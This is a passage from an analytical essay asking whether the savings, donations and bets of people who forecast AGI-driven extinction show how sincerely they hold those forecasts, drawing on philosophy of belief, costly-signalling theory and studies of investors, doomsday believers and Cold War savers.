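Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Giving away 80% of $10 billion would still leave a founder with $2 billion and would hardly change their daily life, so the personal sacrifice is probably smaller than Kaufman's. The pledge is also consistent with any forecast of when AGI will arrive, because it is a promise to give eventually.

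Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which gives the pledged shares a market price and should make them easier to sell. But companies usually stop insiders from selling for some months after a listing, so a founder who had given little by early December might have been waiting until he or she could sell. How fast the founders give once they can sell will be better evidence of urgency than the pledge, although those who agree with MacAskill would still give slowly.

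Field reports in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that for years OpenAI did not let current and former staff donate their shares, which frustrated many of them. Some who received six-figure grants in 2019 could give millions once the company changed the policy. Before then, the lack of share donations was not evidence of what employees believed, because the company's rules prevented them from donating.

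People also break pledges. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates and opposes stricter regulation. About a year later, after a backlash, Brockman reportedly decided not to fulfil the promise (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

### Risk aversion when the money is for others

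Altruists who decline to bet can less easily cite risk aversion as their reason. Suppose a woman with $50,000 can flip a coin to win $12,000 or lose $10,000. She would gain $1,000 on average, but under the logarithmic utility described in the previous section she should refuse, because at her level of wealth losing $10,000 would lower her utility by more than winning $12,000 would raise it.

Suppose she would give any winnings to a cause with a $100 million budget and take any loss out of her donations to it. The cause will have almost the same budget whether she wins or loses, so its last dollar will do almost the same amount of good. If the good it does also grows with the logarithm of its budget, the risk cancels only about 60 cents of the $1,000 gain, so she should flip the coin.

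The difference is just as large for put options. The 40-year-old in the previous section, who saw an 8% chance of a crash in which her puts would return 18 times their cost, should spend only about $2,600 of her own savings on them. But if she had set aside $10,000 for charity, she could spend all of it on puts and have, on average, 0.08 × 18 × $10,000 = $14,400 to give next year. That is better than donating the $10,000 now, unless a dollar given next year will do less than about 70% as much good as a dollar given now.

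This near-neutrality to risk applies only to money that she would otherwise give away, so she can still be cautious with the money she needs for rent. Altruists should also care about risks that many donors share. If AI shares collapse, a cause that relies on donors with AI wealth could lose much of its funding at once, and each remaining dollar would do more good. This gives altruists another reason to own puts. It also makes bets on a boom less attractive, including MacAskill's, since his charity would receive the winnings when other donors were rich.

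Urgency is a much better excuse for not betting than risk aversion. Suppose a donor sees a 20% chance of extinction within five years and thinks a dollar then will do half as much good as a dollar today. A bet that ties up $10,000 for those five years must return an average of $25,000 if people survive to do as much good as donating the money now, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 25,000 = 10,000. The 2022 offer to bet on AI milestones by 2030 would have returned $13,333 at most, so she should have turned down such terms even if she was certain to win.

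But the same donor should be keen to borrow. If she borrows $10,000 at 4% above inflation and donates it, she will owe about $12,200 in five years if people survive. By her own reckoning, donating $12,200 then would do only as much good as donating $4,900 today. Caplan could therefore ask donors who think giving is urgent why they don't take out loans to give more. Kaufman has paid off two thirds of his house, and his post mentions no plan to borrow against it. He does say that people shouldn't give so much that they would be destitute if they were wrong. That limit is sensible for a father of three, but it doesn't explain why someone with a large income and no dependants would not borrow at all.

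### Inferring a probability from a donation

Donors can gain status and a sense of belonging, so they have a reason to donate even if their fear is weak. In the LessWrong discussion, simeon_c proposed that funders give Kokotajlo some money or social reward. Another participant thought that people who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold leadership positions in AI safety, so refusing to sign one may have helped Kokotajlo's career. The blogger Scott Alexander told Patel that the sacrifice had struck him as a very strong sign of honesty and helped persuade him to work with Kokotajlo.

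Status is still an unlikely explanation for risking $1.7 million, especially since Kokotajlo had expected only a small news story and some praise from people in AI safety. It better explains ordinary gifts. Effective altruists commonly give 10% of their income, and someone whose friends all do so might give part of their own 10% to an AI safety group just to fit in.

Even when donors don't care about status, their donations are weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Suppose a $1 billion campaign would cut the risk by a tenth. If a donor thinks the risk is 5%, the campaign would lower it to 4.5% and save, on average, 40 million of the world's eight billion people, at $25 each. At a risk of 90%, it would save 720 million, at about $1.40 each. The best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life, so a donor with either estimate should give to the campaign.

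If saving a life elsewhere costs $5,000, the campaign is the better choice for anyone who puts the risk above 0.025%. If the campaign would cut the risk by only a thousandth, the threshold rises to 2.5%, and both people should still donate. A gift to AI safety is therefore decent evidence that the donor does not consider the danger negligible, but it barely helps distinguish a 5% forecast from a 90% one.

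Whether a donor thinks the money will help can matter more than the forecast. A man who puts extinction at 90% and thinks no campaign could change that has no altruistic reason to fund one. Altruism also doesn't explain why he is still saving for retirement, so it is fair to ask him Caplan's question about enjoying the final years.

Past gifts can also be an outdated guide to what a donor believes. Most of Grilo's donations had gone to AI safety, but he had little fear of extinction when he bet against Colbourn.

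A schedule for future gifts is more informative about dates. Kaufman expects to have given away all his savings outside retirement accounts by 2028, so he evidently thinks the next few years matter most. But his post gives three reasons, any of which could have led to the same plan: he fears a disaster, expects everyone to become rich, and thinks wealthier donors are about to arrive. One reader of the post asked whether they could agree on a bet about the arrival of transformative AI. Kaufman had just published a detailed account of his household's finances, but readers could not work out from it what odds he would accept.

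## Social conformity and beliefs that do not guide action

Kaufman rearranged his finances once he decided that the next few years mattered most. Someone who agrees with him about AI may still have the same pension and mortgage as before, without having worked out whether this is the best plan. One explanation is that the forecaster believes the forecast but conforms to how other people handle money. A less flattering explanation is that some beliefs affect what people say much more than what they do.

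### Ordinary life as a ready-made plan

The LessWrong essay with the apologetic birthday card treats conformity as the main reason people with extreme forecasts lead normal financial lives. People who expect an ordinary future can follow a familiar plan: go to university, find a well-paid job, buy a house, and save for retirement. Those who expect a catastrophe would have to invent their own, with little more to draw on than survivalist videos and vague advice on forums.

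Most people don't invent a plan even when the choice is simple. In 1998, a large American company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) at 3% of their pay unless they opted out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) that 86% of workers hired under this rule took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves but had had longer to do it. In Denmark, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2014) estimated that about 85% of savers were passive. They ignored tax incentives to save but ended up with more savings when their employers automatically paid more into their pensions.

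A forecaster therefore reveals little about what she expects if her employer enrolled her in a pension years ago and she has never looked at the account since. But inertia doesn't explain why someone would open a new pension, or raise their contributions, after coming to expect extinction. It is also a weaker excuse once somebody has raised the subject, as Bloom did with the professor.

Conformity is more plausible when it costs little. Take the 40-year-old from the section on saving. Suppose she thinks the yearly risk of extinction is h but copies people who expect none, and so spends about $80,000 every year. By her own forecast, this is as bad as following her best plan after losing a fraction of her lifetime wealth equal to

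1 − A(0.03 + h/2)² / [A(0.03) × A(0.03 + h)]

where A(x) = (1 − e^(−50x)) / x is the value today of $1 a year for 50 years, discounted at the rate x.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Lifetime wealth lost by conforming | Equivalent loss of spending each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | $360 |
| 22% | 2.6% | $2,100 |
| 39% | 8.8% | $7,100 |
| 50% | 15% | $12,000 |

If her forecast is close to Hubinger's, a better plan is worth about a dollar a day to her. She could easily decide that this doesn't justify the trouble of making one, so her conformity would be consistent with her forecast. If her forecast is close to Soares's, doing what her neighbours do would cost her about $12,000 a year. That figure is somewhat too high, because her best plan relies on loans she might not get, but the cost would still be large.

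The LessWrong essay also argues that odd financial choices make people less trusted, especially those trying to convince officials that AI is dangerous. In its example, a sceptic asks a pessimist about retirement savings. The pessimist proudly describes a last round of life's pleasures, a well-stocked bunker and large donations to PauseAI, and the sceptic backs away.

A campaigner who wants officials to take her seriously has good reason not to build a bunker or give up a respectable job. But that gives her little reason to keep paying into a pension, because officials wouldn't see if she halved her contributions. Her husband probably would, and if he doesn't share her forecast, he may object to spending money that is partly his. For couples, this may be a more common obstacle than officials' opinions.

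### Beliefs that people state but do not use

Suppose a researcher called Anna argues on panels that AGI will very probably arrive by 2030 and kill everyone. She also pays into a pension that she plans to start drawing in 2060. She isn't lying, and she has never thought about what her colleagues do with their money. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several explanations for cases like hers.

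In *Reflective Beliefs* (2017), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier draws on a distinction that the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed in works including *Intuitive and reflective beliefs* (1997). Mercier explains that people form intuitive beliefs by seeing things and drawing simple inferences, or by being told of things they could have seen for themselves. Someone who believes there is a table in the living room will walk around it, put dishes on it and consider its size when inviting guests. A reflective belief depends on a further belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "someone I trust says that God knows everything". Christians who sincerely say that God knows everything may still try to hide their thoughts from him. Nobody can perceive omniscience, so the idea affects what they say about God but has little effect on their everyday behaviour.

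Anna's forecast may be reflective in this sense. She accepts it because of arguments, graphs and people she trusts, and she has never seen a superintelligence or an extinction. She answers honestly when someone asks her about 2030, but when a payslip arrives she thinks about retirement as she always has.

On Mercier's account, Anna's forecast might still be excellent. His examples of reflective beliefs include the belief that the Earth goes around the sun, held by people who still think of the sun as rising and setting. His account also allows for Anna to change. People choose their pension contributions using forms and tables of expected returns, and a reflective belief can enter that kind of reasoning, which people don't use when they flinch or pray. If Anna were a programmer who watched AI take over her work, she could also form an intuitive belief that her salary was at risk. She might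 then save more for unemployment while her forecast of extinction still had no effect on her finances.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier describes another sign of the difference. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents usually keeps quiet for fear of retaliation. People who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to talk about it freely, as though the agency would never harm them. Bloom's professor also spoke freely, getting laughs with a story about human extinction. But he had no reason to think that AI would punish him for a talk, so his good cheer is weak evidence that he wasn't afraid.

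The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen proposes a sharper division. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that people use the word "belief" for at least two attitudes. (He uses "credence" for a religious attitude, not for a probability.) Factual beliefs have three features:

- They guide behaviour in every setting where they are relevant.
- They supply the background for other thoughts. Anyone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will imagine it sinking, because they believe that marble sinks.
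- They tend to give way to contrary evidence.

Religious credences generally lack these features. People feel that they ought to hold them, elaborate on them freely and revise them on the word of special authorities. Van Leeuwen cites research by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as present and powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but in other settings treat death as the complete end of a person. He also cites a study of people leaving cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values, such as discovering that a guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt.

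Two people can hold the same claim with different attitudes. Van Leeuwen's example is the claim that Mao's policies did not cause famine. A student who misread a textbook may hold it as a factual belief, while a committed Maoist may hold it as a credence. Similarly, two people on Anna's panel could both say "2030", one as a plain prediction and the other as part of their identity. Van Leeuwen adds that his theory doesn't imply that factual beliefs are true or that credences are false.

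If Anna's forecast is a credence, it guides how she acts at conferences but not how she handles her money. We could test this by asking her a question that seems unrelated to AI, such as what her daughter should study or where she would like to live in 2045. Someone who factually believed the forecast would find the question about 2045 strange. If Anna chats happily about a cottage by the sea, she isn't taking her forecast into account when she thinks about other things.

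Other philosophers doubt that the division is so sharp. Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, surveys evidence that ordinary factual beliefs also vary with the setting, and that supernatural beliefs often do guide behaviour. Members of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, for example, made financial choices that fitted its prophecy for 2011. Van Leeuwen defends his distinction against Levy in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. Even if the distinction is sound, it doesn't show how many people hold a given belief in the religious way. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises him for offering no systematic evidence on how many religious people are make-believers and how many are true believers, and nobody has made such a count among AI forecasters.

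### Partial belief

The accounts above assume that Anna has some kind of belief. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks that in many such cases it is not quite right to say that the person has the belief or that they lack it. He follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom believing that the ice is thin means being prone to say so, skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn others. Someone may be prone to do only some of these things.

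One of Schwitzgebel's characters, Kaipeng, is completely convinced by the Stoic arguments that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield. Another, Ben, reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it the next two mornings. Kaipeng's case resembles Anna's, but Ben's may be closer, because he has no feelings about the bridge to overcome and just fails to use what he knows when he gets into the car.

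Schwitzgebel allows for "excusing conditions", which explain a failure to act without counting against the belief. A man who thinks the ice is thin may fail to warn the other skaters because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy seeing them fall in. Risk aversion, a refusal from the bank and a plan to give money away all excuse AI forecasters in the same way. But Schwitzgebel insists that the excuses must have limits, since otherwise people could explain away any behaviour. If Anna needs one excuse for her pension, another for overpaying her mortgage and a third for starting a 20-year savings plan, it becomes more accurate to say that she partly believes the forecast.

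Some other philosophers say that Anna believes whatever she affirms on careful reflection, and that habit explains the behavior that doesn't match. At least one would say that she believes what she acts on. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, suggests that a person's confidence can change with the context, so Anna might be 80% sure on stage and 10% sure at the bank. On that view she is sincere in both places, and the challengers are wrong to look for a single number. Schwitzgebel also thinks that one number is often inadequate, because a person can argue almost like someone who fully believes a claim but react very differently.

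His later essay *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* argues that we should say people fully believe something only if they generally live accordingly. He favors this demanding standard partly because it encourages people to examine themselves. Cowen and Caplan would probably welcome it. But it is a proposal about how to use the word "believe", so adopting it would not reveal anything new about Anna, who would still argue for AGI by 2030 while saving for 2060.

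### Behaviour that would distinguish the explanations

Anna's pension is consistent with all these accounts, and also with her exaggerating. What she does next should depend on which explanation is true.

| Explanation | What Anna would probably do |
|---|---|
| Conformity | Save less if her employer lowered the default rate or her colleagues cut back |
| Reflective belief | Leave the pension alone until someone asks how it fits with 2030, then see the conflict and change something |
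| An attitude like religious credence | Keep the forecast away from her money even after a reminder, and doubt it only if she lost faith in the people she learned it from |
| Partial belief | Turn down a ten-year project because of AI but keep the pension, and go on like this after noticing the mismatch |
| Exaggeration | Give a much lower probability in private, or when an accurate answer earns her money |

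A reminder is the easiest of these tests to run. Bloom's question to the professor was such a reminder. What the professor did with his pension over the following year would have been more informative than his silence at the festival.

Anna's response to evidence is harder to interpret. If AI progress slowed and she moved her AGI forecast from 2030 to 2033, she might be updating sensibly or protecting a belief she could not give up. It would help to know whether she had said beforehand what would change her mind, as Barnett and Besiroglu did when they listed their seven milestones.

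### Fear as a bond within a group

Cowen's remark on Marginal Revolution about the "social glue" of a dramatic fear suggests a motive for holding a belief like Anna's. In his interview, Mercier describes how such a bond might work, using an idea he credits to the anthropologist Pascal Boyer called burning bridges. A recruit to a small, distrustful group says something that outsiders find offensive or absurd. Other groups will then no longer accept the recruit, which gives the members more reason to trust him or her. Mercier calls this explanation hypothetical.

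The bridge-burning explanation fits AI forecasters only in part. People burn bridges by repelling outsiders, but the professor who spoke at a festival entertained outsiders by predicting extinction. A group held together by fear would also probably admire members who publicly gave up their pensions. Yet both people who answered Annapurna's question on LessWrong argued against saving less.

Caplan's own work suggests a simpler motive. He has argued that voters hold foolish opinions about policy because being wrong does them almost no harm, whereas buying the wrong car costs them a lot. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he broadly agrees, with some caveats. Anna's forecast, if wrong, likewise does her almost no harm while her pension stays intact. This helps to explain why Caplan wants bets, which give people a reason to be careful about what they say.

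Neither motive would show that the forecast is wrong, but either would give outsiders less reason to rely on a person's word. If members of a group would repeat a forecast regardless of the evidence, the number of people repeating it is weak support for it, and an outsider has to examine their arguments instead. The same applies to sceptics, who also face pressure to agree with their colleagues.

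### Displays that support a claim

Audiences seldom have the time or knowledge to check a forecaster's arguments, so they look at what the forecaster does. Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, which shows the dogs that a chase would probably fail. A sick or injured gazelle can't jump like this, so the dogs can rely on the display. The jump is a costly signal, an act too difficult for those who lack the quality it signals.

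Joseph Henrich applied a related idea to human beliefs in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*. People learn most of what they know from others, so they can be misled by anyone who gains by spreading a claim they don't believe. Henrich argues that learners protect themselves by giving more weight to a claim when the speaker does something that would be foolish if the claim were false. For example, a guide might say that a wild mushroom is safe and then eat it. A guide who believes the claim gives up nothing by eating the mushroom, but one who doesn't would think they were risking death. Henrich first called such acts "inferentially potent displays" and renamed them credibility-enhancing displays in the 2009 version of the paper.

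Spending one's savings is a display of this kind for someone who predicts extinction. If the chance of extinction within ten years is 39%, the 40-year-old does best to spend $122,000 in the first year and 2.5% less each year after that. She gains from this plan if she believes the forecast. A pretender who expected no extinction and followed the plan for life would lose about $230,000, or 11% of lifetime wealth. At a 10% forecast, the display is almost worthless as evidence of belief, because a pretender would lose only about $10,000.

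But audiences don't watch anyone for 50 years, so a pretender could spend $122,000 in one year, tell everyone about it and then go back to normal. By the same calculation, that would be as bad for them as losing about $15,000, since they would enjoy most of what they bought. A campaigner might well think a reputation for sincerity was worth that much. A pretender would be much less likely to refuse to sign away the right to criticise OpenAI, as Kokotajlo did, because refusing puts much more money at risk.

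### Experiments on climate researchers

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested how audiences react to experts who don't follow their own advice. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes their two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans. Each person read one of 18 versions of a story in which a leading climate researcher advises an audience to fly less and use less energy at home. In some versions, an audience member then asks about the researcher's own habits.

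Participants rated six statements about the researcher, which produced a credibility score from −1 to +1. The average was 0.55 when the researcher had a modest, efficient home and 0.00 when he had a large one with a high energy bill. Participants cared less about flying, perhaps because it seemed to be part of the job. Buying carbon offsets improved the researcher's credibility but did not fully restore it.

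In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated the comparison with 3,646 people and reported scores of 0.51 for the efficient home and 0.07 for the wasteful one. This time the researcher also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Support for five of them was about 0.2 points lower, on a five-point scale, when he had the wasteful home. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

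Credibility therefore fell much more than support for what the researcher recommended. Part of the reason may be that two of the six statements in the credibility score are about his behaviour (that it is consistent with his advice, and that he has good reasons for it). Those two alone could move the score by up to 0.67, more than the whole gap of 0.44. Participants may have rated him lower for hypocrisy without thinking much less of his science.

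In a second experiment, the researcher had reduced a previously large carbon footprint, and this restored most of his credibility. A forecaster who has just cut her pension contributions might regain credibility in the same way.

In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Gregg Sparkman and Attari (2020) tested whether an advocate can also live too sustainably. They told 2,362 Americans about Katherine Branner, who recommends a renewable electricity plan. Half read that she was a leading scientist and half that she was a neighbour. The researchers also varied whether they described her life as unsustainable, somewhat sustainable or highly sustainable. In the highly sustainable version, she never flies, eats no meat or cheese and has one of the most efficient homes in the country. The results are below.

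| Branner's way of life | Credibility (−1 to +1) | Interest in her electricity plan (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.24 | 2.73 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.57 | 3.06 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.56 | 2.96 |

Moderate effort brought all the benefit. Going further may have reduced interest slightly, although that difference could be due to chance. Participants also judged the scientist more harshly than the neighbour for living unsustainably, which lowered the scientist's credibility from 0.56 to 0.18 and the neighbour's from 0.59 to 0.31.

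These experiments measure what audiences think of a speaker, not whether the speaker is sincere, and the participants were reacting to fictional people. Attari said in 2016 that nobody yet knew whether the effect lasts or influences lawmakers, the people many AI campaigners most want to persuade.

The comparison with AI is also loose. A climate researcher whose home wastes energy ignores his own advice and adds to the problem he describes. Anna doesn't tell audiences to stop saving, and her pension doesn't bring AGI any closer unless it is heavily invested in AI companies. Audiences may therefore forgive her ordinary pension more readily than his high energy use. The nearest equivalent to the wasteful home is probably a well-paid job at a company racing to build AGI.

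Still, forecasters face a similar dilemma. People like Bloom suspect that Anna doesn't mean what she says if she lives conventionally, but if she empties her pension and buys a bunker, an official may decide that her judgement is poor and discount her forecast. The experiments support the first problem better than the second, since participants did not clearly penalise even the strictest version of Branner. But people might be harsher on someone who empties a pension because of AI, since that isn't a familiar and respectable choice like giving up meat.

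Branner's results suggest a moderate course. Anna could cut her contributions to the amount her employer matches, keep a reserve in case she is wrong, and explain both decisions when asked. But this behavior would be easy to fake, because someone who gave extinction only a 5% chance could do the same while giving up little.

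## How closely money follows belief where it has been measured

Anna is invented, but researchers have studied both the beliefs and the finances of real people, including investors, followers of a doomsday preacher and Americans who feared nuclear war. The findings give some idea of how much sincere people usually change their finances when their beliefs change.

### Vanguard's investors

Since 2017 the asset manager Vanguard has regularly emailed some of its American clients a survey about the stock market and the economy. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues matched 46,419 responses from the first three and a half years to the respondents' Vanguard holdings. The average respondent was about 60 and had $520,000 in their Vanguard accounts.

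Clients held 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares for each extra percentage point of return they expected from shares over the next year. If two clients were alike except that one expected a return of 4% and the other 9%, the second would typically hold about 3.5 points more in shares, for example 69.5% instead of 66%.

Standard theory predicts a much larger difference. In the formula from the section on short positions, one more point of expected return raises the best fraction in shares by

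0.01 / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

With a risk aversion of 4 and a standard deviation of 20%, each extra percentage point of expected return should raise an investor's holding by 0.01 / (4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. The optimist should therefore hold 31 points more than the other client. With a risk aversion of 6, the figure is 4.2 points, still six times the clients' actual response.

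Caution doesn't explain why these clients adjusted their investments so little to fit their own forecasts. Giglio and colleagues calculate that a client would need a risk aversion of 36 to respond as weakly as the average respondent. But someone with a risk aversion of even 30 should keep only about 5% of their money in shares, and these clients kept 67.5%.

Part of the gap comes from careless or rounded answers, which make the link between belief and money look weaker than it is. Each client gave both a single expected return and probabilities for several ranges of returns. Using both answers to correct for random errors raises the measured response from 0.69 to 1.18. The rest of the gap narrows among people who watch their accounts, trade often and feel sure of their forecasts.

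| Clients | Extra percentage points in shares for each point of expected return |
|---|---|
| All, after correction for random errors | 1.18 |
| Replace less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.74 |
| Replace more than 4% a month | 1.76 |
| Log in less than once a month | 1.05 |
| Log in at least seven times a month | 1.64 |
| Not very or not at all confident in their forecast | 0.81 |
| Extremely confident | 1.45 |
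| Trade often, log in often, extremely confident and use a tax-sheltered account they manage themselves | 3.55 |
| Theory, with a risk aversion of 4 | 6.25 |

The 3.55 estimate comes from a small group, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 6. Even so, it suggests that obstacles such as inattention and taxes explain much of the weak response.

Clients with extreme forecasts seem to have acted on them less, per percentage point, than clients with moderate ones. When Giglio and colleagues excluded everyone who expected a loss or a gain above 15%, the uncorrected figure rose from 0.69 to 1.16. Some of those excluded may have misread the question. But if the pattern is real, it is a problem for a test aimed at people whose forecasts are far outside the usual range.

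Clients who had changed their minds about the market were also no more likely than others to trade before the next survey they answered. When they did trade, their new beliefs affected what they bought and how much. The link between belief and trades was stronger when clients had just added new money worth at least a fifth of their account. What a forecaster does with a bonus or an inheritance may therefore be especially good evidence of what they believe.

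During the crash of March 2020, these investors' average expected return for the next year fell by more than four percentage points. The formula implies that they should have cut the share of their portfolios in stocks by at least 25 percentage points. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025) report in *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* that the average client sold little. The clients who had been most optimistic sold the most, but their sales lowered that share by only about one percentage point.

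Inferring belief from a portfolio is even harder. Clients' shareholdings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. A client who held 26 points more in shares than otherwise similar clients could be expected to forecast a return only about one point higher. Most of the variation in portfolios came from something other than beliefs about the coming year.

The survey covers shares, economic growth and bonds, not AI, but one question comes close to the boom forecast. On average, clients gave a 3.1% chance that the American economy would grow by more than 9% a year for three years. Clients who expected faster growth tended to expect higher returns on shares. But among clients who expected the same returns, those who expected faster growth did not hold noticeably more shares. This fits Caplan's objection to market tests, that prices may already reflect the forecast.

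The response has remained weak. By June 2025 the survey had 109,506 responses, and the 2025 review reports almost the same figures, 0.69 before correction and 1.10 after. The review also reports that among older Americans, a one-point rise in the perceived chance that shares would gain went with a rise of only 0.4 points in the chance of owning any. Professional asset managers responded more, putting 2 to 4 percentage points more into American shares for each extra point of long-run return they expected over safe assets. Their clients' rules on what they may hold probably kept them from responding even more.

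These investors disagreed about a few percentage points of return, whereas AGI forecasters also disagree about whether they will be alive. Vanguard also attracts people who prefer to buy funds and leave them alone, although its clients traded at least as often as ordinary retirement savers elsewhere. On the other hand, only 2.5% to 4% of people answered the survey when Vanguard first contacted them, and they were richer and more active than those who didn't. The average client's investments may therefore follow their beliefs even less closely than these figures suggest.

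### The prophecy of 21 May 2011

Harold Camping, the president of Family Radio, taught that God would take true believers up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that the rest of the world would be destroyed within months. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) used his followers' shared belief in that date to run an experiment very close to the test Caplan and Cowen have in mind.

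Shortly before 21 May, they offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 straight away and a larger sum four weeks later, when the date would have passed. The larger sum went as high as $500. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, members of a Protestant church that also expects Christ to return but sets no date. (The church grew out of a movement that had expected him in 1844.)

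Almost all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to even $500 later. The Adventists would generally wait for a far smaller premium. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere, and that they persisted even when acting on them meant giving up more money.

The comparison group matters because people turn down later money for many reasons. They may be impatient, short of cash or doubtful that a researcher will really send the payment. Suppose an Adventist is just willing to wait for $7. If a follower is equally impatient and equally trusting, but thinks there is a probability p that the world as they know it will end first, then the follower should be just willing to wait for

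7 / (1 − p)

A follower who turns down $500 must therefore have a p above 1 − 7/500, or 98.6%. The follower's impatience and distrust don't have to be measured separately, because the Adventist's $7 already includes both. An observer can't tell fear of extinction from impatience by looking at one person's spending, as discussed in the section on saving, but can do so by comparing two groups that are alike in other ways.

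The design also avoids most of the objections that AI forecasters raise. The sums were too small for risk aversion to matter. Nobody needed a bank loan or relied on other traders panicking in time. The followers only had to respond to a choice that a researcher offered them, without risking their savings or replanning their lives. They could also spend or give away the $5 before the date.

Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) said of the result that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment. Eight years later, Cowen used the same blog to ask why people who fear AI don't short the market. The result is also evidence against the view that religious beliefs about the end of the world never affect how people handle money.

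But this does not prove that the followers' credence was above 98.6%. Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as something people may want for its own sake, on the model of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile because the possible reward is infinite. A follower who thinks the prophecy is only 60% likely to be true might still turn down $500 for fear that arranging to collect money after Judgment Day would show a lack of faith and keep them out of heaven. The follower might also be ashamed to take the later payment if other members could find out.

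The followers' choice also suggests that they were not just calculating. Someone certain of the prophecy could have chosen the $500 and borrowed $5 from a friend until June. They would have had the same $5 to spend before the date, and $495 more if Camping was wrong. Critics made the same objection to Colbourn's bet with Grilo. Borrowing probably didn't occur to the followers, and few people would go to such trouble over $5, but the option means that even this choice did not force a perfectly shrewd believer to give anything up.

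The groups also totaled only a few dozen people, and those still following Camping a few weeks before the date were probably the most committed of all his listeners. The experiment shows that a sincere forecast of doom can determine a financial choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens among everyone who repeats such a forecast.

The same offer would reveal nothing about most AGI forecasters. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would put the risk over four weeks at about 0.5%, which would justify asking for about three cents more than the $5. To test such a person, a researcher would need to delay the larger payment for years. The table shows what payment in ten years would be worth as much as $100 now, assuming 3% yearly impatience and 3% inflation.

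| Chance of extinction within ten years | Later payment worth $100 now |
|---|---|
| 0% | $181 |
| 10% | $201 |
| 50% | $361 |
| 90% | $1,810 |
| 99% | $18,100 |

A person who doesn't fear AI but discounts future money by 8% a year would ask for $290, more than the patient person with a 10% forecast. A researcher could easily detect a sincere 99% forecast like the one Bloom heard, even without a comparison group. Detecting a 10% forecast would require comparing two large groups with very similar patience, and both groups would have to trust the researcher to pay in 2036.

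### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Cold War fears resemble AGI forecasts more closely in timing and probability. For years, many people in rich countries thought a war that might kill them was fairly likely within a decade, though nobody could say when. The economist Joel Slemrod found some evidence that such people rearranged their finances, although a LessWrong commenter relayed the argument that they seldom did.

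Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared private saving with fear of war in 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Gallup had asked people in each country to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 to 10, and Slemrod measured fear by the share who put it at 50% or more. In the United States this share averaged 54.5%, and private saving was 9.6% of income. In Italy the figures were 28.4% and 19.5%. But Sweden's share was about as low as Italy's, and Sweden saved even less than the United States.

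Slemrod estimated that a country's saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower when the share of people frightened of nuclear war was ten points higher, after adjusting for income growth, the age of the population, state pensions and how many older men still worked. The result depends on giving more weight to larger countries. When he weighted every country equally, the estimate fell to about 2.2 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect. Leaving out the United States barely changed the weighted estimate. The published version, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod 1990), covers 19 countries and reports the same 4.1 points.

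That estimate looks too large to be the effect of fear alone. If ten more people in every hundred become frightened and nobody else changes, those ten must each cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower total saving by 4.1% of total income. In the lifetime spending model, the 40-year-old earning $100,000 cuts her saving that much if she puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 39%. For fear alone to explain the estimate, nearly everyone who told Gallup that war was likely would have to cut their saving about as much as is optimal in the model, but Vanguard's investors made only a fraction of the changes their beliefs implied.

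Events later in the decade also fit the 4.1-point estimate badly. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that the share of Americans who saw at least a 50% chance of world war fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. By that estimate, the fall should have raised American saving by about nine percentage points of income, but the household saving rate drifted down. Rising share prices and easier credit may have hidden some effect of the reduced fear of war, but probably not one that large.

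Other studies avoid comparing countries. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) compared American saving since the Second World War with measures of the threat, such as the Doomsday Clock, which a group of atomic scientists moves closer to midnight when they think the danger is growing. Saving tended to be lower when the threat seemed greater. Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent pattern in the national figures of several countries in 1985, but they did find that among individual Americans who saved at all, the more frightened saved less.

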